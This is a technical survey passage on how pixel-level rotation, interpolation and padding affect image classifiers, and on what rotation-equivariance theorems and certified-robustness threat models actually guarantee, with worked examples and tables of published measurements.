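Padding also makes errors harder to trace, because once a program has saved the rotated array, the next operation treats the invented values like any other pixels.

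### How the unknown surroundings affect the interior

With bilinear interpolation, the padding rule affects only output pixels whose source points lie near or outside the border. Sinc interpolation uses every pixel in a row, including unrecorded ones beyond the frame. In *Influence of Unknown Exterior Samples on Interpolated Values for Band-limited Images*, Simon and Morel calculated how far the effect of these unrecorded pixels reaches.

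For a row of white noise with variance 1, treated as zero outside the frame, the mean squared error at position t is at most

(sin²(πt)/π²) (1/δ + 1/Δ),

where δ and Δ are the distances to the nearer and the farther end of the row. The error vanishes at the pixels themselves and is largest halfway between them. In the middle of a row of 151 pixels, the bound allows an error of about 5 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. Treating the row as periodic, which is the wrap-around rule, at most doubles the bound on the squared error.

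The error falls slowly with distance from the border, as one over the square root of the distance for noise-like texture and as one over the distance for smooth images.

To test this on real images, Simon and Morel interpolated between the pixels of a narrow strip, first using only the strip and then using the much wider image it came from. For a finely textured picture of a town, the two results differed by 0.7 grey levels even at the centre of the strip, 75 pixels from the border, which is more than twice the error of 8-bit rounding. They estimate that the effect becomes negligible, compared with rounding, about 750 pixels from the border, but most images that classifiers receive are far smaller than that.

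With spline interpolation, by contrast, the border error in the same test died out quickly, but a constant error remained throughout the interior, larger than that of the sinc methods. A short kernel distorts fine detail everywhere, while a long one spreads error from the unknown surroundings into the image. The exact rotations of pixel arrays avoid this problem only because they define the rotation on the array itself, without reference to a scene beyond the frame.

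### Traces that reveal a rotated file

Interpolation leaves a pattern that a program can detect without seeing the original image. The noise variance in a bilinearly rotated image depends on the offsets a and b, which change regularly from pixel to pixel. The noise level therefore rises and falls in a regular grid of bands. For turns of up to 30 degrees, the bands repeat every

1/(2 sin(θ/2)) pixels,

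which is 57 pixels at 1 degree and 5.7 pixels at 10 degrees.

Image forensics, the search for signs of editing in picture files, can use such patterns. A detector removes the coarse content of the image, squares what is left and takes a Fourier transform. Regular bands produce sharp peaks, whose positions give the angle. In an image N pixels wide, the transform separates frequencies about 1/N cycles per pixel apart, which corresponds to an angle of 1/N radians, or about 0.11 degrees for 512 pixels.

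Under ideal conditions the trace is strong. The main wave in the variance has an amplitude of about 30 per cent of the average variance. If the original image is pure Gaussian noise, rotating a 64×64 patch by 10 degrees should produce a peak about eight times as high as the typical random fluctuation. The trace is harder to detect in real photographs, because scene texture hides the noise and file compression alters it. Better kernels also weaken the trace, since they keep the noise level more even.

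Rotating a square image by a multiple of 90 degrees leaves no such trace, because all the offsets are 0. At other angles, rotation also changes the image's sharpness and noise, so if a network's accuracy drops on rotated test images, the new orientation may not be the only cause.

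## Rotation-equivariant networks: what the theorems guarantee and what tests measure

A convolutional network detects patterns in an image by sliding small arrays of weights, called filters, across it. An ordinary network must learn separate filters for horizontal and vertical edges, while a rotation-equivariant network learns one filter and applies rotated copies of it. The theorems about such networks cover ideal rotation of continuous images and right-angle rotations of pixel arrays, but not an image file that software has rotated by 30 degrees.

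### How a group convolution shares a filter

Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, describe a network for image recognition whose first layer has the standard form. For an image f, a filter k, a position p and a rotation g, the layer computes

F(p, g) = Σ f(q) k(g⁻¹(q − p)),

where the sum runs over all pixels q. With C4 this gives four output arrays, called feature maps, one for each orientation of the filter.

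Now turn the image by h, so that its value at q becomes f(h⁻¹q). Writing q = hq′, the output is

Σ f(q′) k(g⁻¹(hq′ − p)) = Σ f(q′) k((h⁻¹g)⁻¹(q′ − h⁻¹p)) = F(h⁻¹p, h⁻¹g).

Rotating the image moves the feature values without changing them. Each feature map rotates with the image, and the maps shift cyclically across the orientations. The same argument applies to later layers, whose filters also extend over the orientations. Taking the maximum or average over all positions and orientations at the end produces scores that do not change when the image rotates.

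The proof substitutes q = hq′, which requires hq′ to run through the same grid as q′. This is true for right-angle turns, and for every angle on the plane, where an integral replaces the sum. At 45 degrees on the grid, most of the points hq′ lie between pixels, and the rotated filter needs weights at positions between its stored ones.

Researchers call the group of right-angle turns and shifts p4. The groups p8 and p12 use turns by multiples of 45 and 30 degrees instead, and p4m adds reflections to p4.

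### From an equivariant layer to a rotated file

To conclude that a classifier is invariant to rotated image files, one has to argue as follows:

1. Every layer is equivariant under a group action T.
2. A chain of equivariant layers is equivariant, and pooling over positions and orientations makes the scores invariant, so F(T_g x) = F(x).
3. Rotating the file x by the angle g produces T_g x.
4. Therefore the scores do not change when someone rotates the file.

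Step 3 fails except at right angles. The theorem for arbitrary angles takes T to be ideal rotation, but the image file is rotated on a pixel grid. Better engineering cannot remove this mismatch completely, because a continuous score that is exactly invariant to 45-degree rotation with bilinear interpolation, for all images, can depend on at most the centre pixel.

The effect is large for the nine-pixel image with a single bright pixel. If the filter has the same pattern, with weight 1 just right of its centre, its response at the centre of the image is 1. The response is still 1 after a quarter turn of both image and filter, but it falls to 0.586² + 2 × 0.207² = 0.43 after a bilinear 45-degree turn of both. It would fall much less for a smooth image and a smooth filter.

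### Error in the input and error in the network

Let f now be the ideal picture, S f the array a camera records from it, A_θ a pixel-level rotation and N the network's scores. The change in the scores when someone rotates the file is

N(A_θ S f) − N(S f) = [N(A_θ S f) − N(S R_θ f)] + [N(S R_θ f) − N(S f)].

The first bracket compares a rotated file with a fresh photograph of the rotated scene, so it contains the error from resampling, cropping and padding. The second compares two fresh photographs, so it contains only the error from the camera's grid and the network. When a pathologist turns the slide under the microscope, only the second kind of error arises. Rotating the saved image adds the first.

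Several parts of a network contribute to the second bracket:

- **Filter interpolation.** A 45-degree copy of a filter is an approximation, whether the program interpolates between stored weights or samples a formula on the grid.
- **Strides.** To save computation, many layers evaluate their filter only at every second position, and a turn can change which positions those are.
- **Padding.** Layers add artificial values around each feature map, and these values affect the output near the border.
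- **Non-linear steps.** Networks usually replace negative values with 0 between layers. This commutes with moving whole pixels but not with averaging them. Halfway between pixels with values −1 and 1, interpolation gives 0. If the program first replaces the −1 with 0, interpolation gives 0.5.

### A bound for steerable convolutions

Steerable convolutions match a filter against the image at every orientation and store the result as Fourier coefficients in the angle. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (Kundu and Kondor, 2025) derives these convolutions from this pattern matching and bounds the equivariance lost on a grid.

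Their measure of interpolation error starts from the weight I(p, q) that interpolation at a point p gives to a pixel q. For a rotation g, they define Δ(g) as the largest possible value of

|I(gp, q) − Σ I(p, z) I(gz, q)|,

where the sum runs over all pixels z. The first term interpolates once, at the rotated point. The second interpolates to build a rotated array and then interpolates again in that array. For right-angle turns the two agree and Δ is 0. For a bilinear 45-degree turn, Δ is at least 0.62. This follows from the nine-pixel example, where turning the bright pixel there and back left 0.379 instead of 1.

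The filter has its own grid of n equally spaced sampling points on each of several circles. Kundu and Kondor prove that the filter is exactly steerable for a rotation if Δ is 0 and the rotation also maps these sampling points to each other. In two dimensions, a quarter turn does so only if n is a multiple of 4.

For other rotations about a pixel, the error of a layer is at most

C (2Δ(θ) + n^{−α}) Σ ‖f(q)‖,

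where C depends on the filter's radius, the interpolation method and the size of the weights. The exponent α is 1 for linear interpolation and 0 for nearest-neighbour. With linear interpolation, doubling n therefore halves the last term, while with nearest-neighbour the term stays the same.

Kundu and Kondor conclude that more sampling points do not reduce the error with nearest-neighbour interpolation. In two dimensions, more points do reduce the sampling error, although the bound stays the same. Nearest-neighbour values along a circle jump at only finitely many angles, so a sum over n equally spaced points still approaches the integral at a rate of 1/n.

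With either method, n counts sampling points inside the filter, not pixels in the image. Increasing n leaves Δ unchanged, so the bound never approaches 0 at 45 degrees. The bound is also loose because it multiplies the error by the sum of the feature sizes over the whole image.

### Bounds that shrink with the pixel width

Work on image restoration, which removes noise, rain or blur, has produced bounds on equivariance error that do approach 0 as the mesh size h (the pixel spacing for a scene of fixed size) shrinks. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2023) announced the first such bound for a network of any depth at any angle in *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration*. Bai, Fu and colleagues (2025) quote one in terms of h, the filter width p and the number t of rotations in the group in *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration*.

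*Rotation-Equivariant Self-Supervised Method in Image Denoising* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to U-Nets, which shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the network learn a stretched version of the rotation group that suits its data. The parameters w describe the learned stretch, and ŵ describes the stretch that would fit the data best.

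| Source | Network | Bound on the equivariance error |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Equivariant convolutional network | C₁h² + C₂ph/t |
| Liu and colleagues | U-Net, angles in the group | R₁h + R₂h² |
| Liu and colleagues | U-Net, any angle | R₁h + R₂h² + R₃h/t |
| Tan and colleagues | Learned transformations | C̃‖w − ŵ‖ + Ch² |

The U-Net's h term comes from its changes of resolution. Liu and colleagues prove that each shrinking step adds an error of at most 2√2 Gh and each enlarging step at most 2(√2 + 1)Gh, where G is the steepest slope of the underlying feature map. The h² term comes from the convolutions.

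These bounds apply to a new photograph taken after the rotation, because both Liu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues define the rotated array by rotating the ideal picture and sampling it again. This definition leaves out the first bracket in the decomposition above, so the bounds do not cover resampling a stored file.

The theorems also assume smooth images. The product Gh is roughly the largest change from one pixel to the next. If that change is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a shrinking step adds an error of at most 0.028. If a sharp edge takes the feature from 0 to 1 within one pixel, the bound is 2.8, which exceeds the whole scale and so excludes nothing. The theorems only require slopes and curvatures to be bounded, which Tan and colleagues consider easy to satisfy in practice, but the guarantee is weak when the slopes are steep.

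A third assumption is that the filter's curvature stays bounded as the pixels get smaller. Otherwise, the term 8F₁H₂p²h² in Tan and colleagues' bound for a single layer does not shrink. Here F₁ is the largest value in the image and H₂ is the filter's largest curvature. The curvature stays bounded if the filter keeps its physical size and covers more pixels. But a trained 5×5 filter stays 5×5. When h halves, the filter's physical width also halves and its curvature quadruples, so H₂h² does not change.

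The resulting error can appear even on a uniform image. A 3×3 filter with weight 1 at one corner and 0 elsewhere gives a response of 1 on a uniform white image. Rotating the filter by 45 degrees with bilinear interpolation and cropping it to the same 3×3 frame leaves weights that add up to 0.5, so the response drops to 0.5 at every image resolution. Smoother filters confined to a disc reduce this error.

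The learned transformation adds the term C̃‖w − ŵ‖, which does not shrink with h, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to find ŵ. If the network learns to stretch one axis more than the other, it is no longer built for true quarter turns. A p4 network then loses its exact symmetry, though the symmetry it learns may fit photographs better.

Since nobody can make h infinitely small or t infinitely large, Bai and colleagues use ordinary convolutions and, during training, penalize the squared difference between rotating before the layers and rotating after them. This lets the network keep as much equivariance as its data support. They also show that strict symmetry under only four angles distorts features. In a trained p4 network, the features of circular shapes came out almost square.

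Liu and colleagues tested trained denoising networks by comparing the result of rotating an image and then denoising it with the result of denoising it and then rotating it. They defined the error as the squared difference between the two results, divided by the squared size of the output. It was 0.233 for an ordinary network and 0.068 for the equivariant one. Taking the square root of each error gives a difference of about 48 per cent of the output's size for the ordinary network and 26 per cent for the equivariant one. The equivariant network was clearly better, but still far from exactly equivariant.

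They attribute the better denoising to the lower equivariance error. Their third network, which mixes ordinary and equivariant parts, does not quite fit this explanation. Its equivariance error was 0.076, slightly higher than the equivariant network's, but on one set of test photographs with moderate noise it reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.12 decibels, compared with 29.05 for the equivariant network and 28.17 for the ordinary one.

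### One pixel of input size

At right angles the theorem for grids is exact, but a stride can break one of its assumptions. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a layer slides a window of width k over an input of width i in steps of s pixels, starting at the top left. The last window may end before the right edge, leaving a strip of (i − k) mod s unused pixels there and another along the bottom. After a quarter turn, the layer leaves out different parts of the picture. Exact equivariance therefore requires

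(i − k) mod s = 0

for every layer.

To test this, they trained a small p4 network to tell an image from its own quarter turn, which should be impossible for an invariant network. It had one layer of 3×3 filters with a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding on each side. On a 32×32 image, where (32 − 3) mod 2 = 1, the network learned to separate the two versions perfectly. On a 33×33 image, where the remainder is 0, it could not. The padding adds 2 to the width, so it does not affect the remainder.

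Networks can learn to exploit the defect without being trained specifically to do so. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a p4 version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The equivariance error in its last stage rose during training and ended higher than in the untrained network. Photographs have a usual way up, so orientation helps to classify them. The researchers also report that a similar network learned to break its symmetry on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images without a natural orientation. That result is less clear, because they describe the final-stage error as falling in the text but rising in the figure caption.

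They then compared networks that were identical except for input size, so that only one met the condition. The next table gives the percentage of correct labels for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Dataset | Network | Upright images | Average over 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Exact p4 | 93.41 | 93.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Approximate p4 | 94.80 | 79.19 |
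| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.20 | 52.68 |
| ImageNet | Exact p4 | 72.55 | 72.55 |
| ImageNet | Approximate p4 | 72.48 | 60.01 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 70.00 | 48.10 |

The exact networks have the same accuracy in both columns, as the theorem requires. The approximate network's average on CIFAR-10 includes the upright images, so its accuracy on the other three orientations must be lower, about 74 per cent. These turns involve no interpolation, so all of the loss comes from inside the network.

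Exact symmetry can also reduce accuracy. On upright handwritten MNIST digits, the exact p4 network labelled 97.69 per cent correctly, while networks whose input was one pixel smaller or larger reached 98.52 and 98.42 per cent respectively, probably because a network invariant to half turns has trouble telling a 6 from a 9. When the training digits came in all orientations, the three networks performed equally well.

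### Right angles and 45 degrees in REViT

Zaheer and colleagues give the most detailed recent measurements. They built REViT, a transformer, for several rotation groups. They took 1,024 test images per dataset and rotated each by every element of the group except the identity. They measured the error as the mean absolute difference between the features of the rotated image and the rotated features of the original. They also counted how often the predicted label stayed the same.

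| Dataset | Group | Error after first layer | Error before classification | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | p4 | 0 | 0.000015 | 100% |
| Rotated MNIST | p8 | 0.0013 | 0.0186 | 99.37% |
| Rotated MNIST | p12 | 0.0013 | 0.0166 | 99.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | p4 | 0 | 0.000019 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | p8 | 0.0029 | 0.0436 | 100% |
| PatchCamelyon | p4 | 0 | 0.000044 | 100% |
| PatchCamelyon | p8 | 0.0035 | 0.0404 | 99.72% |
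| PatchCamelyon, stride 2 | p4 | 0.0291 | 0.0428 | 99.45% |

For 90-degree rotations, the first layer is exactly equivariant, and the tiny errors in later layers are of the size expected from floating-point rounding. For 45-degree rotations, the error before classification is about a thousand times larger.

The averages for p8 understate the error at 45 degrees because three of the seven rotations tested are right-angle turns with practically no error. The other four must therefore average 7/4 of the published figure, or 0.033 on rotated MNIST. The published spread supports this: if three errors are 0 and the other four are equal, the standard deviation is 0.87 times the mean, and the figures for rotated MNIST and CIFAR-10 match this ratio to within 1 per cent. For p12, three of the eleven rotations are right-angle turns, and the other eight average 0.023.

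Zaheer and colleagues attribute the error in the first layer to interpolation of the input. This is plausible, but their test cannot separate this cause from others. The first layer also uses filters rotated by 45 degrees, and the comparison requires rotating the feature maps by 45 degrees, which adds interpolation error that comes from the comparison rather than from the input or the network.

In the last row of the table, the p4 network has a stride of 2 in its first layer. It was no longer exactly equivariant even at right angles, and its first-layer error was eight times that of the p8 network without the stride. The condition of Edixhoven and colleagues explains the loss of exact equivariance if the filter has an odd width, as most filters do. PatchCamelyon images are 96 pixels wide, so adding equal padding on both sides and subtracting an odd filter width always gives an odd number,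 which is not divisible by the stride of 2.

Zaheer and colleagues also tested angles outside the groups. With random rotations between 0 and 360 degrees and random flips, the label stayed the same in 97.0 per cent of cases on average, compared with 85.4 per cent for an ordinary transformer trained without rotated examples. Building in more rotations did not reliably help. The p8 networks scored 96.1 per cent, lower than the p4 networks at 97.2 per cent.

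### How a test can hide or inflate the error

A network that fails at 45 degrees can still have an error of 0 when tested only at right angles. Averaging right angles with other angles lowers the measured error, as in the p8 averages.

**Choice of images.** MNIST digits have a black background, so black padding matches it. Rotated MNIST images also lose less detail when tested, because they have already been rotated once and a second rotation removes less than the first. In their simulation, Kundu and Kondor instead fed random noise to small untrained networks and rotated it in steps of 5 degrees. Interpolation damages noise much more than photographs, so this test exaggerates the error for ordinary images, but it is still useful for comparing filters under equal conditions. Filters built by interpolation had much smaller errors than filters defined directly on the pixel grid.

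**Masks and interpolation.** Edixhoven and colleagues blackened everything outside a central disc in both training and test images, so that the network could not recognize a rotated image by its black corners. They also used bilinear interpolation because nearest-neighbour lowered accuracy. Both choices are reasonable for isolating the effect of orientation, but the results then apply only to masked, bilinearly rotated images, not to the full frames with black corners that a user might upload.

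Zaheer and colleagues measured the equivariance error of their ImageNet model with random weights, to isolate the architecture's contribution. Edixhoven and colleagues found that training can increase this error, so the measurement may underestimate the error of the trained network.

**The unit of error.** The published numbers are not on a common scale:

| Source | Difference measured | Divided by |
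|---|---|---|
| Zaheer and colleagues | Mean absolute difference of features | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Squared difference of outputs | Squared size of the output |
| Kundu and Kondor | Largest difference of outputs | Sum of absolute pixel values in the input |
| Edixhoven and colleagues | Square root of the summed squared differences | Number of feature values |

Halving all features halves the first measure without making the network any more equivariant. The last measure's formula, as printed, depends on the size of the feature map. For the same typical difference, a map with a quarter as many values has twice the error. Later stages of a ResNet have smaller maps, so the formula makes them look worse than earlier ones. This size dependence does not affect how the error of a single stage changes during training.

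A test that separated the two brackets would rotate a known shape, sample it afresh, and compare the result with a rotated file. Part of Kundu and Kondor's work comes close to this in three dimensions. The object models in their SHREC17 dataset were rotated before a program converted them to a grid, so no stored array was resampled. Networks trained only on upright objects still did worse on rotated ones than networks trained on rotated objects. In theory, an equivariant network should show no such gap. Here the gap must come from the first conversion to a grid and from the network.

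### When a small error is enough

Defenders of these networks can still argue that the remaining error is harmless. Zaheer and colleagues note that deviations from exact equivariance rarely change the predicted label. For a single image, the label cannot change if the rotation changes every class score by at most ε and the highest score leads the second by more than 2ε.

The size of the error in the features is by itself a poor predictor of how many labels will change. On CIFAR-10, the p8 version of REViT had an error of 0.044 before classification, and none of its labels changed. An equivariant convolutional network in the same test had a smaller error, 0.023, but 5.3 per cent of its labels changed. If none of those changes were at right angles, about 9 per cent of labels changed at the other four angles.

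A small average error is enough when rotations occur by chance and an occasional wrong label is acceptable. A laboratory that classifies images of randomly oriented tissue samples can measure how often rotation changes the label and compare that with the network's ordinary error rate. If rotation changes 0.3 per cent of labels and the network mislabels 10 per cent of images, exact invariance would make little difference. Some loss of symmetry can even raise accuracy on photographs that have a usual way up, as it did on upright CIFAR-10 images.

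A network's average stability under random rotations does not show how often an attacker who chooses the angle could change its predictions. Suppose the predicted label stays the same in 97 per cent of random rotations. The failures could come from 3 per cent of the images, which fail at every angle, or from every image failing within some range of angles about 11 degrees wide (3 per cent of a full circle). Random tests give the same result in both cases, but in the second an attacker could change the label of every image. Ruling this out for a given image requires a bound that holds at every allowed angle and accounts for the interpolation, padding and rounding of the software that rotates the file.

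## Stating a rotation threat model

A threat model states precisely which images an attacker may submit. Without one, no one can bound the damage from an attack. "All rotations of x" is precise enough for ideal rotation, but it leaves most of the attack undefined for stored images.

### Orbits and one-way reachability

Under a group action, the orbit of an image x is the set of all its rotations, {T_g x : g in the group}. If x′ = T_g x, then x = T_{g⁻¹} x′, so another rotation takes x′ back to x. Since two rotations in a row also equal a single rotation, x and x′ have the same orbit. Two orbits are therefore either identical or have no image in common.

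Pixel-level rotation does not divide images into such classes. A 3×3 image that is black except for one white corner becomes entirely black after a 27-degree turn with nearest-neighbour interpolation, because the turn overwrites each corner with an edge pixel, as in the nine-pixel example. No rotation can then recover the original image, because rotating a black image always gives a black image.

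We could try to restore the classes by grouping any two images that share a rotated version. In this example, the 27-degree turn groups all images that differ only at the corners. A 45-degree turn moves the outer pixels one place round the ring, so images that differ only at the edge pixels join the same group. All images with the same centre pixel therefore form one class, and a classifier that gives each class a single label can use only that pixel.

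With bilinear interpolation, a second rotation can also produce images that no single rotation produces. If the nine-pixel image has a single bright pixel at (1, 0), one rotation brightens at most one corner, which is (1, 1) for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, (−1, 1) for angles between 90 and 180 degrees, and so on. Two 45-degree rotations brighten both (1, 1) and (−1, 1). A threat model therefore has to specify how many times the attacker may rotate the image.

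### Four candidate threat models

Let P_θ be a fully specified pixel-level rotation, including rounding, and let B be the set of allowed angles. As before, f is the ideal picture of the scene, R_θ is ideal rotation, and S is the camera's sampling.

| Threat model | Attack set | Attacks covered | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rotation | P_θ x, with θ in B | A file rotated once with the named software | Repeated rotation, other software, added noise, a turned camera |
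| Sequence | P_θₙ … P_θ₁ x, with every angle in B | Repeated rotation with the named software | Other software, added noise, a turned camera |
| Rotation plus error | P_θ x + δ, with θ in B and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Any image within ε of a single rotation | Any image further away, including those from many rotations |
| Turned camera | S R_θ f, with θ in B | A tilted camera, or a turned slide or print | A rotated file with resampling blur and padding |

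*TSS* formally defines a single-rotation model, in which the attacker picks any parameter from a predefined set and the program applies the transformation once to the clean image, using bilinear interpolation for rotation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of definition for camera movements and calls the resulting set the attack space. The model suits a service that lets users rotate an upload once with its own software, but not one that accepts files from anywhere.

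*TSS* calls a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. If rotation with no limit on the angle were resolvable, letting the attacker rotate an image repeatedly would add nothing to the attack set. Resolvability still does not guarantee that the original image can be reached from the transformed one. Gaussian blur is resolvable, because two blurs equal one stronger blur, but no further blur restores the sharp image.

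A threat model that allows a sequence of rotations needs to limit their number as well as the angle. If each rotation is limited to 10 degrees, nine of them can still turn the image by 90 degrees. Limiting the net angle isn't enough either. Roegel's photograph of a house was badly degraded after 80 rotations by 1 degree and back, although the net angle was zero.

A threat model that allows any number of rotations can be too strict. Repeated rotations with bilinear interpolation can fade every 32×32 image to black or nearly black, so a robust classifier would generally have to give them all the same label.

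A threat model can allow a rotation plus an error of size up to δ, which can cover compression, sensor noise and small differences between programs. For the nine-pixel image turned twice by 45 degrees, the closest single turn is by about 65 degrees (or 115, by symmetry), and its distance from the twice-turned image is 0.30. To cover this case, δ would have to be 30 per cent of the original image's length, which is 1. It would then also allow every other change of that size, including many unrelated to rotation.

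The threat model must also specify whether the error is added before or after the rotation. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) defines an attack as a small perturbation followed by a group element. Most of its analysis assumes that the group action preserves distances. If the action is also linear, as ideal rotation is, the order makes no difference. The order does matter with bilinear interpolation. For example, a 45-degree rotation halves an error at the corner (1, −1) of the nine-pixel image, while an error added after the rotation keeps its full size.

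Training a network to resist small pixel changes does not make it robust to rotation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested networks trained to resist small changes at every pixel. These networks did little better than ordinary ones against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and far worse on MNIST. Combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate losses.

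When the camera itself turns, the rotations compose exactly, because each photograph samples the scene rather than an earlier photograph. But the new photograph is not a function of the stored one. Two scenes can give the same stored image even if one has a lamp just above the frame. After the camera turns by 45 degrees, the lamp appears in a corner of one new photograph and not in the other.

A researcher therefore needs information about the scene. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, compute each view from V, a coloured 3D point cloud of a room. They write the view after a camera motion α as φ(x, α), where x is the original photograph, but define it as O(V, α), the projection of the point cloud. Computing the view therefore requires V, even though the notation φ(x, α) mentions only x. With this definition,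 they prove that the angles of successive turns about a fixed axis add.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, note that the need for a complete point cloud limits practical use. They replace the complete cloud with the points visible in a single frame, which a depth camera can record. This requires an assumption about the surfaces the frame does not show.

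Durand and colleagues show that rolling an ideal camera about its viewing axis rotates the image exactly, whatever the focal length, so the geometry is the same as for rotating a file. The centre of rotation is the point where the axis meets the sensor, which may not be the centre of the array. Turning the camera sideways (yaw) or up and down (pitch) changes the perspective. Durand and colleagues still compute the new view by interpolating the stored image, and they acknowledge that padding introduces content that a real camera movement would not.

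### What a complete statement fixes

| Item | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Angles | A continuous range or a list, and the number of rotations |
| Centre | The exact coordinates, such as ((W−1)/2, (H−1)/2) |
| Interpolation | Nearest-neighbour, bilinear, or another method |
| Padding | The rule, and how values change at the border |
| Crop | The size and position of the output frame |
| Rounding | The number format, and whether the program rounds after every rotation |
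| Resolution | The image size at which the rotation takes place |
| Order | Whether resizing, cropping and normalisation come before or after the rotation |
| Other changes | Any shifts, noise or compression that the attacker may add |

A complete statement could read as follows. The attacker rotates an 8-bit 256×256 image once, by any angle from −10 to 10 degrees, about the exact centre of the array. The rotation program uses bilinear interpolation, assigns 0 to every position outside the frame, keeps the image size and rounds the results to whole grey levels. The classifier then crops the central 224×224 pixels and normalises them.

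Changing one item in the threat model, such as the interpolation method, can make a correct proof irrelevant. Suppose a classifier labels a 3×3 image "corner" if any corner pixel exceeds 0.8, and "no corner" otherwise. The image with the bright pixel at (1, 0) is labelled "no corner". After one bilinear rotation by any angle, no corner pixel can exceed 0.586, so the label provably stays the same. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, a 45-degree rotation moves the full value of 1 into a corner, and the label changes.

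Padding can have the same effect. Suppose a classifier labels an image "white" only if every pixel exceeds 0.7. With repeated-edge padding, a uniform white image keeps that label under every rotation. With black padding, where the image fades to black over one pixel, a 45-degree rotation lowers the corners to 0.586 and changes the label.

The order of operations matters even when the operations themselves stay the same:

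- **Cropping.** In the sample statement, the crop keeps 224 of 256 pixels per side. If the rotation comes first, the crop removes all the padding for angles up to almost 9 degrees, because cos θ + sin θ is then at most 256/224. If the rotation comes after the crop, padding enters the classifier's input at much smaller angles.
- **Resizing.** Suppose a program reduces a 1024×1024 photograph to 256×256. If it rotates the large version first, bilinear interpolation blurs the picture over about one original pixel, which is a quarter of a final pixel. If it rotates the small version, the blur covers a whole final pixel.
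- **Normalisation.** Many classifiers subtract an average brightness from each pixel and divide by a typical spread. If the average is 0.5 and the spread 0.25, black becomes −2. A program that rotates the normalised image and pads it with 0 therefore fills the corners with mid-grey instead of black. Away from the padding, normalisation and bilinear rotation give the same result in either order, apart from rounding, because the interpolation weights add up to 1.

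The threat model should also state which processing steps belong to the attack and which to the classifier. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* includes 8-bit rounding in its error estimates for rotation and resizes the larger images to 512 pixels on the short side before the attacker rotates them. It then applies a circular mask and a blur to reduce the interpolation error before classification. The mask and blur are part of the defence, so the guarantee holds only for the classifier used with both.

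Even the angle range varies greatly between studies of "rotation". Engstrom and colleagues allow up to 30 degrees. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark for camera movements with an example range of 0.00025 degrees, which is 120,000 times smaller.

### Certifying a clean image or a received one

A certificate guarantees, by proof or with a stated confidence, that a prediction does not change under any transformation the threat model allows. A researcher with a test set can certify each clean image x against every image the attacker could make from it. The share of images that pass predicts how often the classifier will resist attacks on similar images. A deployed system, however, receives a file x′ that someone may already have rotated, and it has no access to the original x. Its operator wants to know whether x′ gets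 the same label as x.

For additive noise, both cases call for the same calculation. If x′ = x + δ and δ has length at most r, then x also lies within r of x′, because distance is symmetric. Proving that the label is constant within r of the received image therefore shows that the original has the same label. This works even if the attacker's program clips or rounds the values, as long as the final image stays within r of the original.

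Reachability by pixel-level rotation is not symmetric, since one image may rotate to another that cannot be rotated back. Suppose a classifier labels the all-black 3×3 image "blank" and every other image "marked". If the system receives a black image, every rotation of it is also black, so a certificate that the label stays constant under rotation of the received image is valid. But the original image may have had a white corner pixel that a 27-degree nearest-neighbour rotation erased. The certificate does not cover that original, which the classifier labels "marked".

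Schuchardt and colleagues explicitly use the missing symmetry in their analysis of group actions. One version of their attack set contains every image that some group element maps to within ε of x. Because every group element has an inverse, this set equals the other version, which contains every image an attacker can make by changing x by at most ε and then applying a group element.

The two sets differ for pixel-level rotation. Rotating the nine-pixel image by 45 degrees with bilinear interpolation spreads out its bright pixel, and the rotated image belongs to the second set even for ε = 0. No further rotation raises any of its pixels above 0.586, so every rotated version of it differs from the original by at least 0.414. The rotated image is in the first set only if ε is at least 0.414.

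To certify a received image, one has to consider all the originals it could have come from:

{x : P_γ x = x′ for some γ in B}.

This set can be huge. If the received 3×3 image is black and the attacker used the 27-degree nearest-neighbour turn, the four corners of the original could have any values. With 8-bit pixels, that leaves about 4.3 billion possible originals. Bilinear interpolation can narrow the set considerably. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* gives an example in which the attacker's angle lies between 23 and 26 degrees and the received image limits one pixel of the original to between 0.73 and 1.

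If the attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way, the original is at most 30 degrees from the received image. Other images in the attack set can be up to 60 degrees away, since an attacker who rotated by 30 degrees could have chosen −30 instead. Even with ideal rotation, a check within 30 degrees of the received image would cover the original but not all of the alternatives.

### Attacks that vary these choices

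Engstrom and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls when an attacker chooses the rotation. They rotated each image about its centre by up to 30 degrees, then shifted it by up to about 10 per cent of its size, using bilinear interpolation and black padding. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, and counted an image as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for ordinary networks.

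| Dataset | Unchanged images | Random rotation | Worst rotation | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 95.7 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 75.4 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 67.9 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

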